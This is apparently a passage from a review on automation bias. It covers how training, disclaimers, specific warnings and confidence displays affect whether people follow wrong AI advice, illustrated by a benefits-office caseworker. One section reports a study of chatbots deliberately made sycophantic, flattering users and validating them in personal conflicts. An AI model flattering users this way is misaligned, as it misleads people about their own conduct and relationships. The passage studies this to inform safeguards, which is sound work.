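The students distrusted only the function they had seen fail. This is sensible, since a machine can be good at detecting faults and bad at explaining them, but it makes training harder. Bahner and colleagues recommend that training cover every function of the system and the ways each can fail. For the benefits office, this would mean separate practice with misread payslips, overlooked forgeries and wrongly applied rules. Caseworkers would still be unprepared for kinds of error the trainers had not thought of.

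According to Bahner and colleagues, however, Muir and Moray found in 1996 that distrust did spread between separate functions of a system. Such spread would make training easier to design, but it could also lead people to reject good advice from the functions that work.

More checking did not guarantee fewer commission errors. Manzey and colleagues found that only 21% of participants followed the wrong recommendation in the experiment with wrong diagnoses. Training alone cannot explain the difference between this figure and the 74% in the experiment with missed alarms. The 21% represents five of 24 participants, and even if all five came from the half who had only been told about failures, the error rate in that half would have been about 42%. Something else must have differed between the two experiments, or chance played a large part.

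Comparing individuals gives better evidence that checking matters. In the experiment with missed alarms, students who later caught the wrong diagnosis had looked at 89% of the relevant readings for the first nine faults, compared with 49% for those who later followed it. The careful students may have understood the system better, so this does not prove that making the others check more would have helped them catch the error. About a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to refute it, so persuading them to open more would not have helped.

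### What small student experiments can establish

Experiments like these provide good evidence that training can change behaviour, because the experimenters gave each group the same faults in the same simulator and varied what people heard or experienced beforehand. A benefits office that introduced a course and then saw fewer appeals would have much weaker evidence, because the system, the rules or the applicants might have changed at the same time.

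The experiments are much worse at showing how large the effect is. The percentages for the first missed alarm in Berlin come from 8 students out of 10 and 2 out of 11. The difference is 62 percentage points, but with so few people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19 to 81 points. Training probably helped, but the effect could be small or large.

Small samples also make it risky to treat "no difference" as "no effect". Each student in Berlin faced one wrong diagnosis, so the comparison of commission errors is based on 23 yes-or-no results. The study could easily have missed a true difference of 30 percentage points. The finding of no difference is more convincing because the two groups also checked diagnoses to the same extent, measured over nine faults.

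It is harder to say whether the effects would be larger or smaller at work. A student could verify a directive with a glance or a few clicks, while a caseworker might need four minutes with a folder. Someone who leaves a course determined to check everything could keep this up in the simulator but not in a long queue. On the other hand, the students worked for course credit or a fixed payment, and no one depended on their decisions. Caseworkers who know that a mistake could leave a family homeless may take a lesson more seriously.

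All of these experiments tested people soon after training, in sessions of a few hours at most. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found that failures affected people more than correct advice did, but this does not show how long the effect of one failure would last through months of correct advice. None of the training experiments varied the workload, so they cannot show whether training would help less when the queue is longer.

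### Whether training "cannot" prevent the bias

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* claims that training cannot prevent automation bias, and these experiments support that claim if "prevent" means "eliminate". Skitka's best-trained students still followed 43% of wrong directives, and two of the 11 Berlin students who had experienced missed alarms still missed the next one.

But Skitka's lesson and the Berlin students' experience of missed alarms both prevented some errors, so it would be wrong to take the claim to mean that training is useless. Manzey worked on both the Berlin experiments and the review. Two years before the review appeared, he and his colleagues called the experience of failures in training "an effective countermeasure", although they stressed that its effect was specific to the kind of failure.

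The Berlin results also complicate the attentional explanation for why training should fail, because training changed where the students looked, at least during the session. Those who had experienced missed alarms made about 19 checks a minute while the aid was silent, compared with about 14 for the others, although both groups had the same secondary tasks.

Those extra checks may have taken attention away from the students' other tasks. Bahner and colleagues do not report whether students who checked more were slower to respond to the symbol or forgot more of the readings they had to record. If they did, similar training would lead a caseworker with a full queue to check better but leave more applications undecided at the end of the day.

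## Studies of doctors with AI training or long experience

Most participants in the simulator experiments were students, and their training lasted a few hours at most. Doctors know their field far better, and some have also taken long courses on AI. If training or expertise could make people reliably reject wrong advice, the effect should be easiest to see in doctors.

### Doctors with 20 hours of AI training

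In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The course covered what the models can do, how to prompt them, and how to evaluate their output critically. The trial ran in the summer of 2025, and the journal NEJM AI later published it.

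Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for half of the doctors. For the other half, they planted clinically significant errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted the AI, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

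Three doctors then marked the answers without knowing which group each came from. The trial's public registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), describes the marking scheme. Participants earned points for naming plausible diagnoses, listing evidence for and against each one, their final diagnosis, and sensible next steps. A participant who chose the wrong diagnosis could therefore still earn points for listing the evidence against it.

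Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The preprint also reports that the doctors' top choice was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. Over six cases, that is nearly one extra wrong diagnosis per doctor on average.

These averages appear to cover all six cases, including the three in which both groups received sound advice. If the planted errors affected only the other three cases, the gap in those cases was about 28 points, twice the average gap. The doctors also had more than 12 minutes per case, over twice as long as the caseworker with 100 applications a shift. Bad advice therefore did damage even without a long queue, although a shorter time limit might have made it worse.

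The trial shows that doctors can complete a substantial AI course and still be vulnerable to wrong advice. It can't show how much the course helped, because every participant had taken it. Sánchez (2026) makes the same point in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. The course halved the harm if untrained doctors would have lost 28 points, but did nothing if they would have lost 14. Untrained doctors might even have lost less than that, if the course made participants overconfident in their ability to spot mistakes.

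Testing whether training helps would take four groups, with trained and untrained doctors each receiving either sound or flawed advice. Training would help to the extent that it narrowed the difference in performance between doctors given sound advice and those given flawed advice. Comparing the trained and untrained doctors given sound advice would also show whether training led doctors to reject good recommendations. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial of accuracy signals by the same team, can't answer the question because all its doctors had AI training too.

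The trial also had no group working without AI, so some of the 14 points may not be automation bias. Doctors who ignored the flawed recommendations would still have lacked the help that sound ones gave the other group. That help may have been small. Sánchez describes an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues in which doctors scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it. But ready-made recommendations like those in Qazi's trial may be more useful than a chatbot that doctors have to prompt well.

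### Short lessons on AI's limits

Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and can't do. The students then ranked the possible diagnoses for a case, once before they could use an AI chatbot and again afterwards. Accuracy rose overall. It improved for 65 students, fell for 26 and did not change for 94.

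Students who improved and students who got worse both rated the AI as more influential than students who did neither. Hayden and colleagues conclude that students did not reliably tell helpful influence from harmful influence. This is plausible, but the ratings are weak evidence for it because they don't show whether students thought the influence was good. The students' confidence in their new rankings would have been better evidence.

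The students who did worst before using the AI gained the most from it, partly because a student who had already ranked the diagnoses correctly couldn't improve. As in Qazi's trial, there was no group without the teaching, so the 26 students who got worse do not show that the lecture failed, since more might have got worse without it.

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, did include an untaught control group. They randomly assigned students in their last year of high school to that group or to read a text on how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it properly. The students then solved mathematical puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong, and adopted 52.1% of the wrong ones. The text did not significantly reduce this over-reliance, but it made students ignore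 more of the correct recommendations.

That combination is bad, especially in an office where most recommendations are right. If 90 of every 100 recommendations are right and a similar text led the caseworker to reject an extra 5% of those 90, the caseworker would make 4.5 more mistakes. To make as many correct decisions as before, the caseworker would have to catch 4.5 more of the ten wrong recommendations, an improvement of 45 percentage points.

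A more practical lesson had better results with younger pupils. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues ran a two-hour workshop at a French school for pupils aged 13 to 15. The pupils learned how language models work and fail, then practised predicting whether a prompt would produce a good answer, judging the answer, and revising the prompt. Two days later, they used a chatbot to solve six science problems. A control group solved problems from the same pool without attending the workshop.

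Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these prompts left out important information. Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the poor prompts, while the control group accepted 66.7%. For the good prompts, the rates were 74.4% and 79.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This looks like better judgement rather than general suspicion, though the study did not find a significant difference between the workshop's effect on poor prompts and its effect on good ones (p = 0.228). Pupils' later behaviour is stronger evidence of better judgement. After accepting a poor prompt, those from the workshop asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, against 27.9% for the others. Their judgements of whether the chatbot's answers were correct also depended more on how good the prompt had been.

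The workshop may also have made mistaken suspicion less harmful. In the control group, pupils who replaced a good prompt with their own scored about 4.3 points out of 20 lower than when they accepted one. Pupils from the workshop showed no such drop. Wrongly doubting a recommendation does little harm if the caseworker then checks the payslip carefully and still makes the right decision, but it does harm if the caseworker overturns the recommendation on a hunch.

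However, the researchers assigned whole classes according to the timetable, not at random, so the workshop classes might already have been better at science. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. Choosing prompts also differs considerably from approving decisions. The contrast with Puppart and Aru fits the Berlin finding that practice with failures helps more than being told about them, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

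The workshop study also casts doubt on the common practice of evaluating courses by questionnaire. Pupils' answers to questionnaires about AI had almost no correlation with how well they did the tasks (r = 0.01). Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, note that the evidence for AI-literacy training for educators rests largely on self-reports, knowledge tests and interviews. A benefits office that surveyed its staff after a course might find that they felt much more critical of the system, but still not know whether they rejected more of its mistakes. Average results can also mislead, because AI-literacy teaching has worked only for people with certain characteristics, according to *Does More Advice Help?* (2024).

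### Consultants who learned to prompt

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports the largest randomised comparison, run in 2023 with 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group. They worked without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and an overview of prompt engineering. The overview used videos and documents to teach them how to use the tool effectively rather than how to catch its mistakes. Good performance could affect the consultants' bonuses.

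The researchers gave about half of the consultants a business case designed so that GPT-4 would probably get it wrong. The consultants had to advise a company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. A spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but notes from staff interviews held details that changed the answer. The caseworker is in a similar position, with a plausible recommendation on the screen and the contradicting evidence in a folder.

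| Group | Correct answer | Average time (minutes) | Coherence of the argument (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84% | 38 | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 31 | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and overview | 60% | 26 | 7.3 |

The overview seems to have made things worse. The gap of 11 percentage points between the two AI groups could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 1 point better with the overview to 22 points worse. But the consultants who received the overview also spent about five minutes less on the case, which is less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.02). They may have become more fluent with the tool and so more willing to accept its output.

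Their arguments were also slightly more coherent than the other AI group's, according to graders who did not know the right answer. The consultants with the best-presented recommendations were therefore the most likely to be wrong, which would worry a manager who audits decisions by reading the reasons given for them.

The remaining consultants developed a new shoe through a series of tasks that GPT-4 handled well. The overview helped here, with graders giving the work an average of 5.86 out of 10 with the overview, 5.68 with GPT-4 alone and 4.38 without AI. Rejecting the AI's help would have been a mistake on these tasks, so the overview may have reduced under-reliance as well as increasing over-reliance.

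If so, the training had roughly the opposite effect to Puppart and Aru's text. Reading about ChatGPT's limits made students ignore more good advice, while learning to use GPT-4 apparently made consultants accept more bad advice. In both cases, the teaching seems to have changed how much people relied on the AI without making them better at judging when to rely on it. Newer models may well solve the brand case, but people will still need to recognise the cases those models get wrong.

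Many AI courses, including the one Qazi's doctors took, teach both prompting and critical evaluation, and the two parts could work against each other. An office that wants its caseworkers to catch errors should probably test how a course affects their handling of both planted errors and correct recommendations before assuming that any AI training will help.

### Experience in place of AI training

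Years of practice might protect people better than a course, because an expert can recognise a wrong answer without knowing anything about AI. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested this with 27 radiologists, who read 50 mammograms and rated each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for classifying findings in breast images. The researchers chose a suggested rating for every mammogram and presented it as the output of an AI system.

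The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. The very experienced radiologists had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to Inside Precision Medicine.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Fall (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
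| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

Inexperienced radiologists correctly rated, on average, about two of the 12 mammograms that came with wrong suggestions, and moderately experienced radiologists did little better. Very experienced radiologists correctly rated between five and six, so even they got most of these mammograms wrong.

The very experienced radiologists resisted a much larger share of the incorrect suggestions than the inexperienced did, and they also rejected slightly fewer of the correct ones, so they were not just more suspicious. When a suggestion was correct, any wrong rating meant that the radiologist had departed from it, which happened in 17.7% of cases among the very experienced and 20.3% among the inexperienced. This is the pattern of the discerning caseworker, which the text that Puppart and Aru gave to students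 did not produce.

Inexperienced radiologists were significantly more likely than either of the other groups to follow suggestions that made a mammogram look more worrying than it was, which could lead to needless tests. This does not establish that experience helps equally when a suggestion is too low, an error that could lead to a missed cancer.

Sánchez warns against treating these percentages as estimates for real clinics. The system got 12 of 40 mammograms wrong, making it far less accurate than those in clinical use, and no patient depended on the ratings. Nobody read the mammograms without suggestions, so there is no unaided error rate for comparison. The differences between levels of experience are also imprecise, because the three groups had only 27 people in total.

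*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, found a similar pattern when it compared participants' answers before and after they saw an AI's feedback. Wrong feedback reduced accuracy by 9.6 percentage points among students, but by only 4.8 points across all participants. Since the overall figure includes the students, the more qualified participants must have lost less than 4.8 points. Correct feedback raised accuracy by about 13 points both among students and overall.

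Professional experience may offer less protection against omission errors. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI failed to flag, the readers found a median of 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but because the readers also examined the cases without AI, it is easier to attribute the missed cancers to the AI than in the study by Dratsch and colleagues.

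The radiologists had years of practice with mammograms but had seen only ten correct suggestions before the first incorrect one. Dratsch's results therefore help show the value of knowing a job well, but not how much of that value remains after thousands of correct suggestions.

Dratsch has suggested teaching users how a system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). The mammography experiment tested neither. Sánchez describes another experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert. It harmed their accuracy to a similar extent in both cases, which raises a doubt about training that focuses on AI. If people defer mainly because they are unsure of the answer, a benefits office might prevent more errors by teaching its caseworkers the income rules than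 by teaching them how the AI works.

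## Experiments on warnings and disclaimers

A warning takes much less time and effort than a course. An office can add one to every screen, and a caseworker can read it in a few seconds. But warnings differ in how much they help the caseworker decide which folders to open.

A caseworker learns from a general disclaimer only that the system can make mistakes. If ten of the day's 100 recommendations are wrong, the caseworker still has no more reason to open one folder than another, because each recommendation has the same 10% chance of being wrong. The disclaimer can only work if the caseworker responds by opening more folders or reading them more carefully.

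A specific warning names a kind of case that the system often gets wrong, such as applicants who are paid weekly. If the system makes ten errors in 100 recommendations, and eight of them concern the 20 applicants paid weekly, then 40% of the recommendations for that group are wrong, compared with 2.5% for the other 80 applicants. The caseworker could find eight of the ten errors by opening only those 20 folders.

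A warning attached to one recommendation can be even more precise, such as a note that the system could not read the second page of a payslip. Such warnings only help if most recommendations carry none. In Skitka's simulator, the word "Verify" appeared beside every directive, so it was no more informative than a general disclaimer, even though it looked like a warning about that directive.

### Warnings about a biased diagnostic aid

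The best evidence for warnings comes from three experiments by Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*. Participants played doctors diagnosing an invented disease from pictures of tissue. The diagnosis depended on whether dark or light cells were more common in each picture.

For the first 60 pictures, a simulated AI displayed its diagnosis above the tissue. It was right about 50 and wrong about the other ten, which all had the same 40/60 mix of colours. Participants then diagnosed 25 more pictures without the AI. This second phase tested whether they had picked up the AI's bias and would keep making its mistake.

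The first experiment used 175 university students. The researchers told one group that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told another that 80% were correct, and gave a third no figure. The second experiment used 198 people recruited online. About half read that AI "systems are not infallible, they can also be biased", while the others read only that such systems can help reduce human error. The third experiment repeated the second with 243 people and added a group who read the warning but never had the AI's help.

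| Experiment | Message | Errors on the biased mix with AI on | Errors on the same mix with AI off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No figure | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | 80% correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | 20% wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | General warning, never any AI | 4% | 6% |

In the second experiment, the warning reduced the rate at which people followed wrong recommendations by about 13 percentage points. The difference between the groups over both phases was statistically significant (p = 0.005), but the warning accounted for only about 4% of the variation in error rates.

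The warning did not make people reject more correct advice. Both groups misdiagnosed about 6% of the pictures with the opposite mix of colours, where the colours were just as close but the AI was right. The warned participants therefore behaved more like the discerning caseworker than the suspicious one. As in Skitka's simulator, however, participants could confirm a correct recommendation at a glance.

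In the third experiment, with the AI on, the same warning reduced errors by only three percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Averaging the two experiments, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a reduction of about 9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1 to 16. With that reduction, a caseworker who received ten wrong recommendations a shift would accept about one fewer.

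Vicente and Matute nevertheless conclude from the third experiment that the warning protected people from acquiring the AI's bias. Once the AI was off, the unwarned group made significantly more errors than people who had never used it, while the warned group did not. But this doesn't show that the warned group did better than the unwarned group, and the direct comparison between the two was not significant. A rough calculation from the reported averages, without the researchers' correction for multiple comparisons, gives a borderline result (p ≈ 0.05). The second experiment is better evidence that the warning protected people, because warned participants made about half as many of these errors as unwarned participants after the AI was off.

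The researchers also recommend stating a system's error rate instead of its accuracy. This is sensible and takes no extra work, but the first experiment provides little support for it. The difference between the group told "20% wrong" and the group told "80% correct" could easily be due to chance. Only the "20% wrong" group did significantly better than the group given no figure, and only in the second half of the phase with AI.

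The warnings may not have worked by giving people new information. Students who received no figure later estimated that 22% of the AI's recommendations had been wrong, close to the true 17%, yet they followed more wrong recommendations than the other groups did. Their errors increased from the first half of the AI phase to the second, while the informed groups' errors stayed fairly steady. An early warning may instead stop people from relaxing as correct recommendations accumulate.

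People worked quickly in these experiments. The second took about 14 minutes on average, including at least 12 practice pictures, so participants spent less than nine seconds on each picture, or over 400 decisions an hour. But they had no telephone to answer, the paper describes no time limit, and they could check the AI's diagnosis with one look at the picture below it.

Participants without the AI misdiagnosed only 4% of the pictures that the AI got wrong for the other participants, so most people had enough time and skill to correct it. Saving effort and deferring to the AI therefore explain the errors of those who used it better than a lack of time does. A warning can plausibly weaken both tendencies, but it could not give a caseworker the four minutes needed to go through a folder.

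### Following less bad advice and less good advice

Suspicion should do more harm when people can't easily tell good advice from bad. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested this with 400 people recruited online. Each participant answered two difficult reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographed jars. They answered each question alone, then again after reading advice from GPT-4o. The researchers chose the advice so that good and bad advice were about equally common.

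One group received plain advice. A second received the advice with a disclaimer below it that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". For a third, the researchers highlighted in red the words to which the model had assigned a low probability as it wrote them. The fourth received reasoning that left out the final answer, so its members had to work out the answer themselves.

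The table shows how often people followed advice that would have improved their first answer ("good") and advice that would not ("bad"). It excludes cases where the first answer already agreed with the advice. For the jars, following the advice means moving more than halfway towards the suggested number.

| Form of advice | LSAT: good followed | LSAT: bad followed | Jars: good followed | Jars: bad followed |
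|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 80% | 61% |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 74% | 53% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 80% | 58% |
| Answer left out | 58% | 37% | 45% | 45% |

On the LSAT questions, all three changes reduced how much bad advice people followed, but only the disclaimer did so without an apparent drop in how much good advice they followed. Bo and colleagues measured appropriate reliance by dividing the rate of following good advice by the rate of following bad advice. The disclaimer raised this ratio from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04). None of the changes significantly improved the ratio for the jars.

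The evidence that the disclaimer worked is tentative. The study tested three changes on two tasks without correcting for multiple comparisons, so there was roughly a one-in-four chance of at least one result like this even if none of the changes worked. The groups' final accuracy also did not differ significantly in either task.

Highlighting can lead people to reject good advice because it marks where the model was unsure which word to write next, not where it was unsure of the answer. A correct argument can contain many such words, so the red marks can make good advice look doubtful too. Participants who saw them rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than those who received it without highlighting.

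Leaving out the answer made the advice harder to use, whether it was good or bad. In the jar task, people had to finish the calculation themselves, and many seem to have decided it wasn't worth the trouble. They followed good and bad advice equally often. Those who used the advice had to spend longer on it, whereas the disclaimer added little time.

Whether highlighting is worthwhile depends on how often the advice is right. On the LSAT questions, it stopped people from following 18 in every 100 pieces of bad advice but also 14 in every 100 pieces of good advice, which is a slight gain if good and bad advice are equally common. If a caseworker initially disagreed with 100 recommendations, of which 90 were right, the same changes would prevent about two mistakes and cause about 13. The drop in following good advice might be due to chance (p = 0.1), but an office would need to rule out a real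 loss before introducing highlighting.

Bo and colleagues also found that, on the LSAT questions, people gained more confidence when they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than when they made the right choice. A manager who sent only the caseworkers' least confident decisions for a second opinion might therefore miss many of the mistakes.

Participants made only four decisions, the median session lasted under ten minutes, and the paper describes no time limit. Participants also worked out their own answer before seeing the advice, so they could compare the two when the disclaimer reminded them to verify the advice. A caseworker who sees the recommendation first may have no answer of their own to compare it with.

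### Disclaimers that did not change decisions

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports a trial in which a disclaimer like ChatGPT's had no measurable effect. The researchers gave 186 medical students three cases, each written to fit two diagnoses equally well. After choosing one diagnosis, students saw an argument for the other, attributed to ChatGPT. Some also saw a prominent notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes", with advice to check important information.

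Students switched diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the notice and 15.3% without it. They took the advice so rarely without the notice that a warning had little room to reduce switching. The trial was also too small to rule out a substantial effect, since the confidence interval runs from about halving the odds of switching to more than doubling them. Because both diagnoses were reasonable, switching was not a mistake, so the trial can't show whether the notice would help people reject wrong advice.

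Other warnings have changed what people think of an AI without clearly changing what they do. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, studied sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them. They asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot instructed to treat the user's behaviour as justified. Each person wrote eight messages in a single conversation.

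One group saw no label. Another saw a banner stating that the chatbot was an AI, which had no detectable effect on any measure. A second banner added that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and a third also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being. These last two banners made people trust the chatbot less, see it as less objective, and feel less inclined to use it again, but the reductions were small, between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations. Neither banner significantly changed how far people thought they were in the right, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends.

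Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings may give a false sense of protection, which is a reasonable worry, but part of their evidence is inconclusive. Before the experiment, they set 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect that would matter. The two explicit banners reduced people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 and 0.09, but the confidence intervals extend to reductions of 0.19 and 0.20, so the true effect could be large enough to matter. The evidence against an effect that large is stronger for willingness to make amends, at least with the most severe banner, where the interval excludes an improvement of more than 0.09.

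Flattery may also be harder to resist than a wrong recommendation about a stranger. Someone in a quarrel wants to hear that they were right, whereas a caseworker usually has no personal reason to want an application refused. The experiment is therefore evidence against judging a warning by how much it lowers trust, but it is weaker evidence about how caseworkers would respond to one.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes a similar result from a misinformation experiment by Spearing and colleagues. A warning about AI as a source made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims that an AI had generated.

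Blanchard and colleagues reviewed 18 studies of people using AI, most of which involved wrong answers. They concluded that general warnings had the "weakest and most mixed effects", but few of the studies tested such a warning. The review also does not include Vicente and Matute's experiments, which would have made general warnings look somewhat better.

The review also explains why it is hard to learn from a warning that fails. Only two of the 18 studies examined whether people became sceptical, and only six whether they checked anything. The others examined only whether people relied on the AI, so they can't show whether people ignored a warning or believed it and still didn't check.

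### Warnings about particular kinds of case

Blanchard and colleagues think telling people where an AI tends to fail is more promising. The main example in their review is *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023). Participants in three tasks read descriptions of how the AI behaved on particular groups of cases, including those it systematically got wrong. Blanchard and colleagues report that this improved appropriate reliance in all three tasks, but Cabrera, Perer and Hong found that overall accuracy rose in only two, with no significant increase in the third, which involved classifying satellite images.

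Part of the improvement came from people overruling the AI on the kinds of cases it got wrong, though this effect varied considerably. The rest came from people relying on the AI more when a case had no description. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that confining the errors to predictable groups made the AI seem more reliable elsewhere. A specific warning can therefore reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance, which a general disclaimer is unlikely to do.

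This could help a caseworker who can open only 20 of the 100 folders. Choosing at random would cover two of the ten errors on average, while choosing the applicants with weekly pay would cover eight.

But the extra trust in the other 80 recommendations is a risk. Two of them are wrong, and a caseworker who thinks the system's only weakness is weekly pay may approve both without checking them. This resembles the Berlin experiments, in which students became more careful only with the function they had seen fail. If a caseworker has time to check only 20 folders, missing two errors is still far better than missing eight. But a caseworker with time to check everything might do worse with the specific warning than without it.

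The warning also has to be correct. Someone must first discover that weekly pay causes errors, for instance by having experienced staff decide a random sample of applications without seeing the recommendations. If an update fixes that problem and introduces another, a caseworker who follows the old warning will check the wrong folders. A false warning can also reduce trust in a good system. Vicente and Matute cite research in which people were less likely to trust a fair model when it carried a warning about bias.

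A general disclaimer needs less maintenance because it stays true as long as the system makes any mistakes. But the caseworker will see the same disclaimer beside thousands of correct recommendations, and Bo and colleagues caution that people may learn to ignore it.

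## Experiments on confidence displays

Unlike a disclaimer, a confidence display changes from one recommendation to the next, so it can help a caseworker decide which folders to open. Suppose the system in the benefits office shows one of three figures beside each of the day's 100 recommendations.

| Confidence shown | Recommendations | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 50 | 1 |
| 90% | 30 | 3 |
| 70% | 20 | 6 |

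A caseworker with time to open 20 folders could choose the ones marked 70%, which contain six of the ten errors, whereas a random choice of 20 would contain two on average.

This display is calibrated, which means its figures match how often the system is right. For example, 70% of the recommendations marked 70% are right. But calibration alone does not make a display useful. If the system showed 90% beside all 100 recommendations, the display would still be calibrated, but the caseworker would learn no more from it than from a disclaimer.

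A poorly calibrated display can still be useful if it ranks the recommendations correctly. If the three figures were 99%, 95% and 85%, all would be too high, but the caseworker would still do best to open the 20 folders with the lowest figure. A system that shows high confidence in its wrong recommendations is more dangerous. Suppose it mistakes weekly pay for monthly pay and still shows 98%, so that six of the ten errors are marked 98% and only one is marked 70%. Opening the 20 folders marked 70% would then uncover one error, fewer than the caseworker would find on average by choosing 20 at random.

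### Figures that are too high

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how people respond to poor calibration. They asked 126 people to identify the cities in photographs, first alone and then with suggestions from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

People adopted 41% of the wrong advice when the AI was overconfident and 28% when it was calibrated. The overconfident AI improved their accuracy by 7.2 percentage points and the calibrated one by 11.9. The underconfident AI improved it by only 6.5 points, because people rejected more good advice. Only 11 of the 42 people with the overconfident AI noticed that its confidence figures were too high.

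In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told people whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident, and gave them feedback during practice. About three-quarters of those with the overconfident AI now recognised its overconfidence. This group followed wrong advice less often than the equivalent group in the first experiment, but also rejected right advice more often, and its final accuracy did not significantly improve. Learning that the confidence figures were inflated apparently made people doubt the AI's answers, which were as good as before.

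People can learn to correct for inflated confidence figures if they get enough feedback. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge 50 times whether an AI was right, based only on its stated confidence, and told them the answer after each judgement. With an overconfident AI, their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten, about the same as the 86% that people reached with undistorted figures.

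In one group, participants had an AI that was more often right when it was less confident. In that group, 44% failed to learn the pattern, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups. The AI was wrong half the time, so participants saw about 25 errors in a session of about nine minutes, which is far more feedback than caseworkers get.

### Updated confidence for pilots

Aviation provides the clearest evidence that showing a system's confidence in each case is more useful than giving one figure for its overall reliability. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006), 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a neural network to help them detect and deal with ice on the aircraft. Half of the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw continual updates of its confidence.

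The pilots who saw updated confidence information had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. Both groups knew that the aid could be wrong, so a reminder of its fallibility cannot explain the difference. Greater suspicion probably does not explain it either, since a pilot who rejects good advice about ice can also stall the aircraft.

Pilots shown updated confidence information were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work. These reversals may account for part of the benefit, and they would be hard to reproduce in a benefits office, where staff rarely discover mistakes so quickly.

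Research on alarms also favours graded information. On-off alarms often give many false alarms. Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, point out that people then either ignore alarms, which is unsafe, or check them all, which leaves less time for other work. An alarm with several levels can show how likely the problem is to be real. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk report an experiment in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* in which people made fewer wrong decisions with three levels than with an on-off alarm, and fewer still with four.

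### A traffic light for doctors

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi and colleagues, June 2026) reports a trial of a confidence display for doctors. Seventy-two doctors with AI training diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, along with a percentage and a traffic light for each recommendation.

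This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the team's 2025 trial, planted errors had lowered scores by 14 points, so the display may have prevented about half of the harm. That comparison is rough because the two trials involved different doctors and a different AI. The confidence interval also includes effects too small to matter much.

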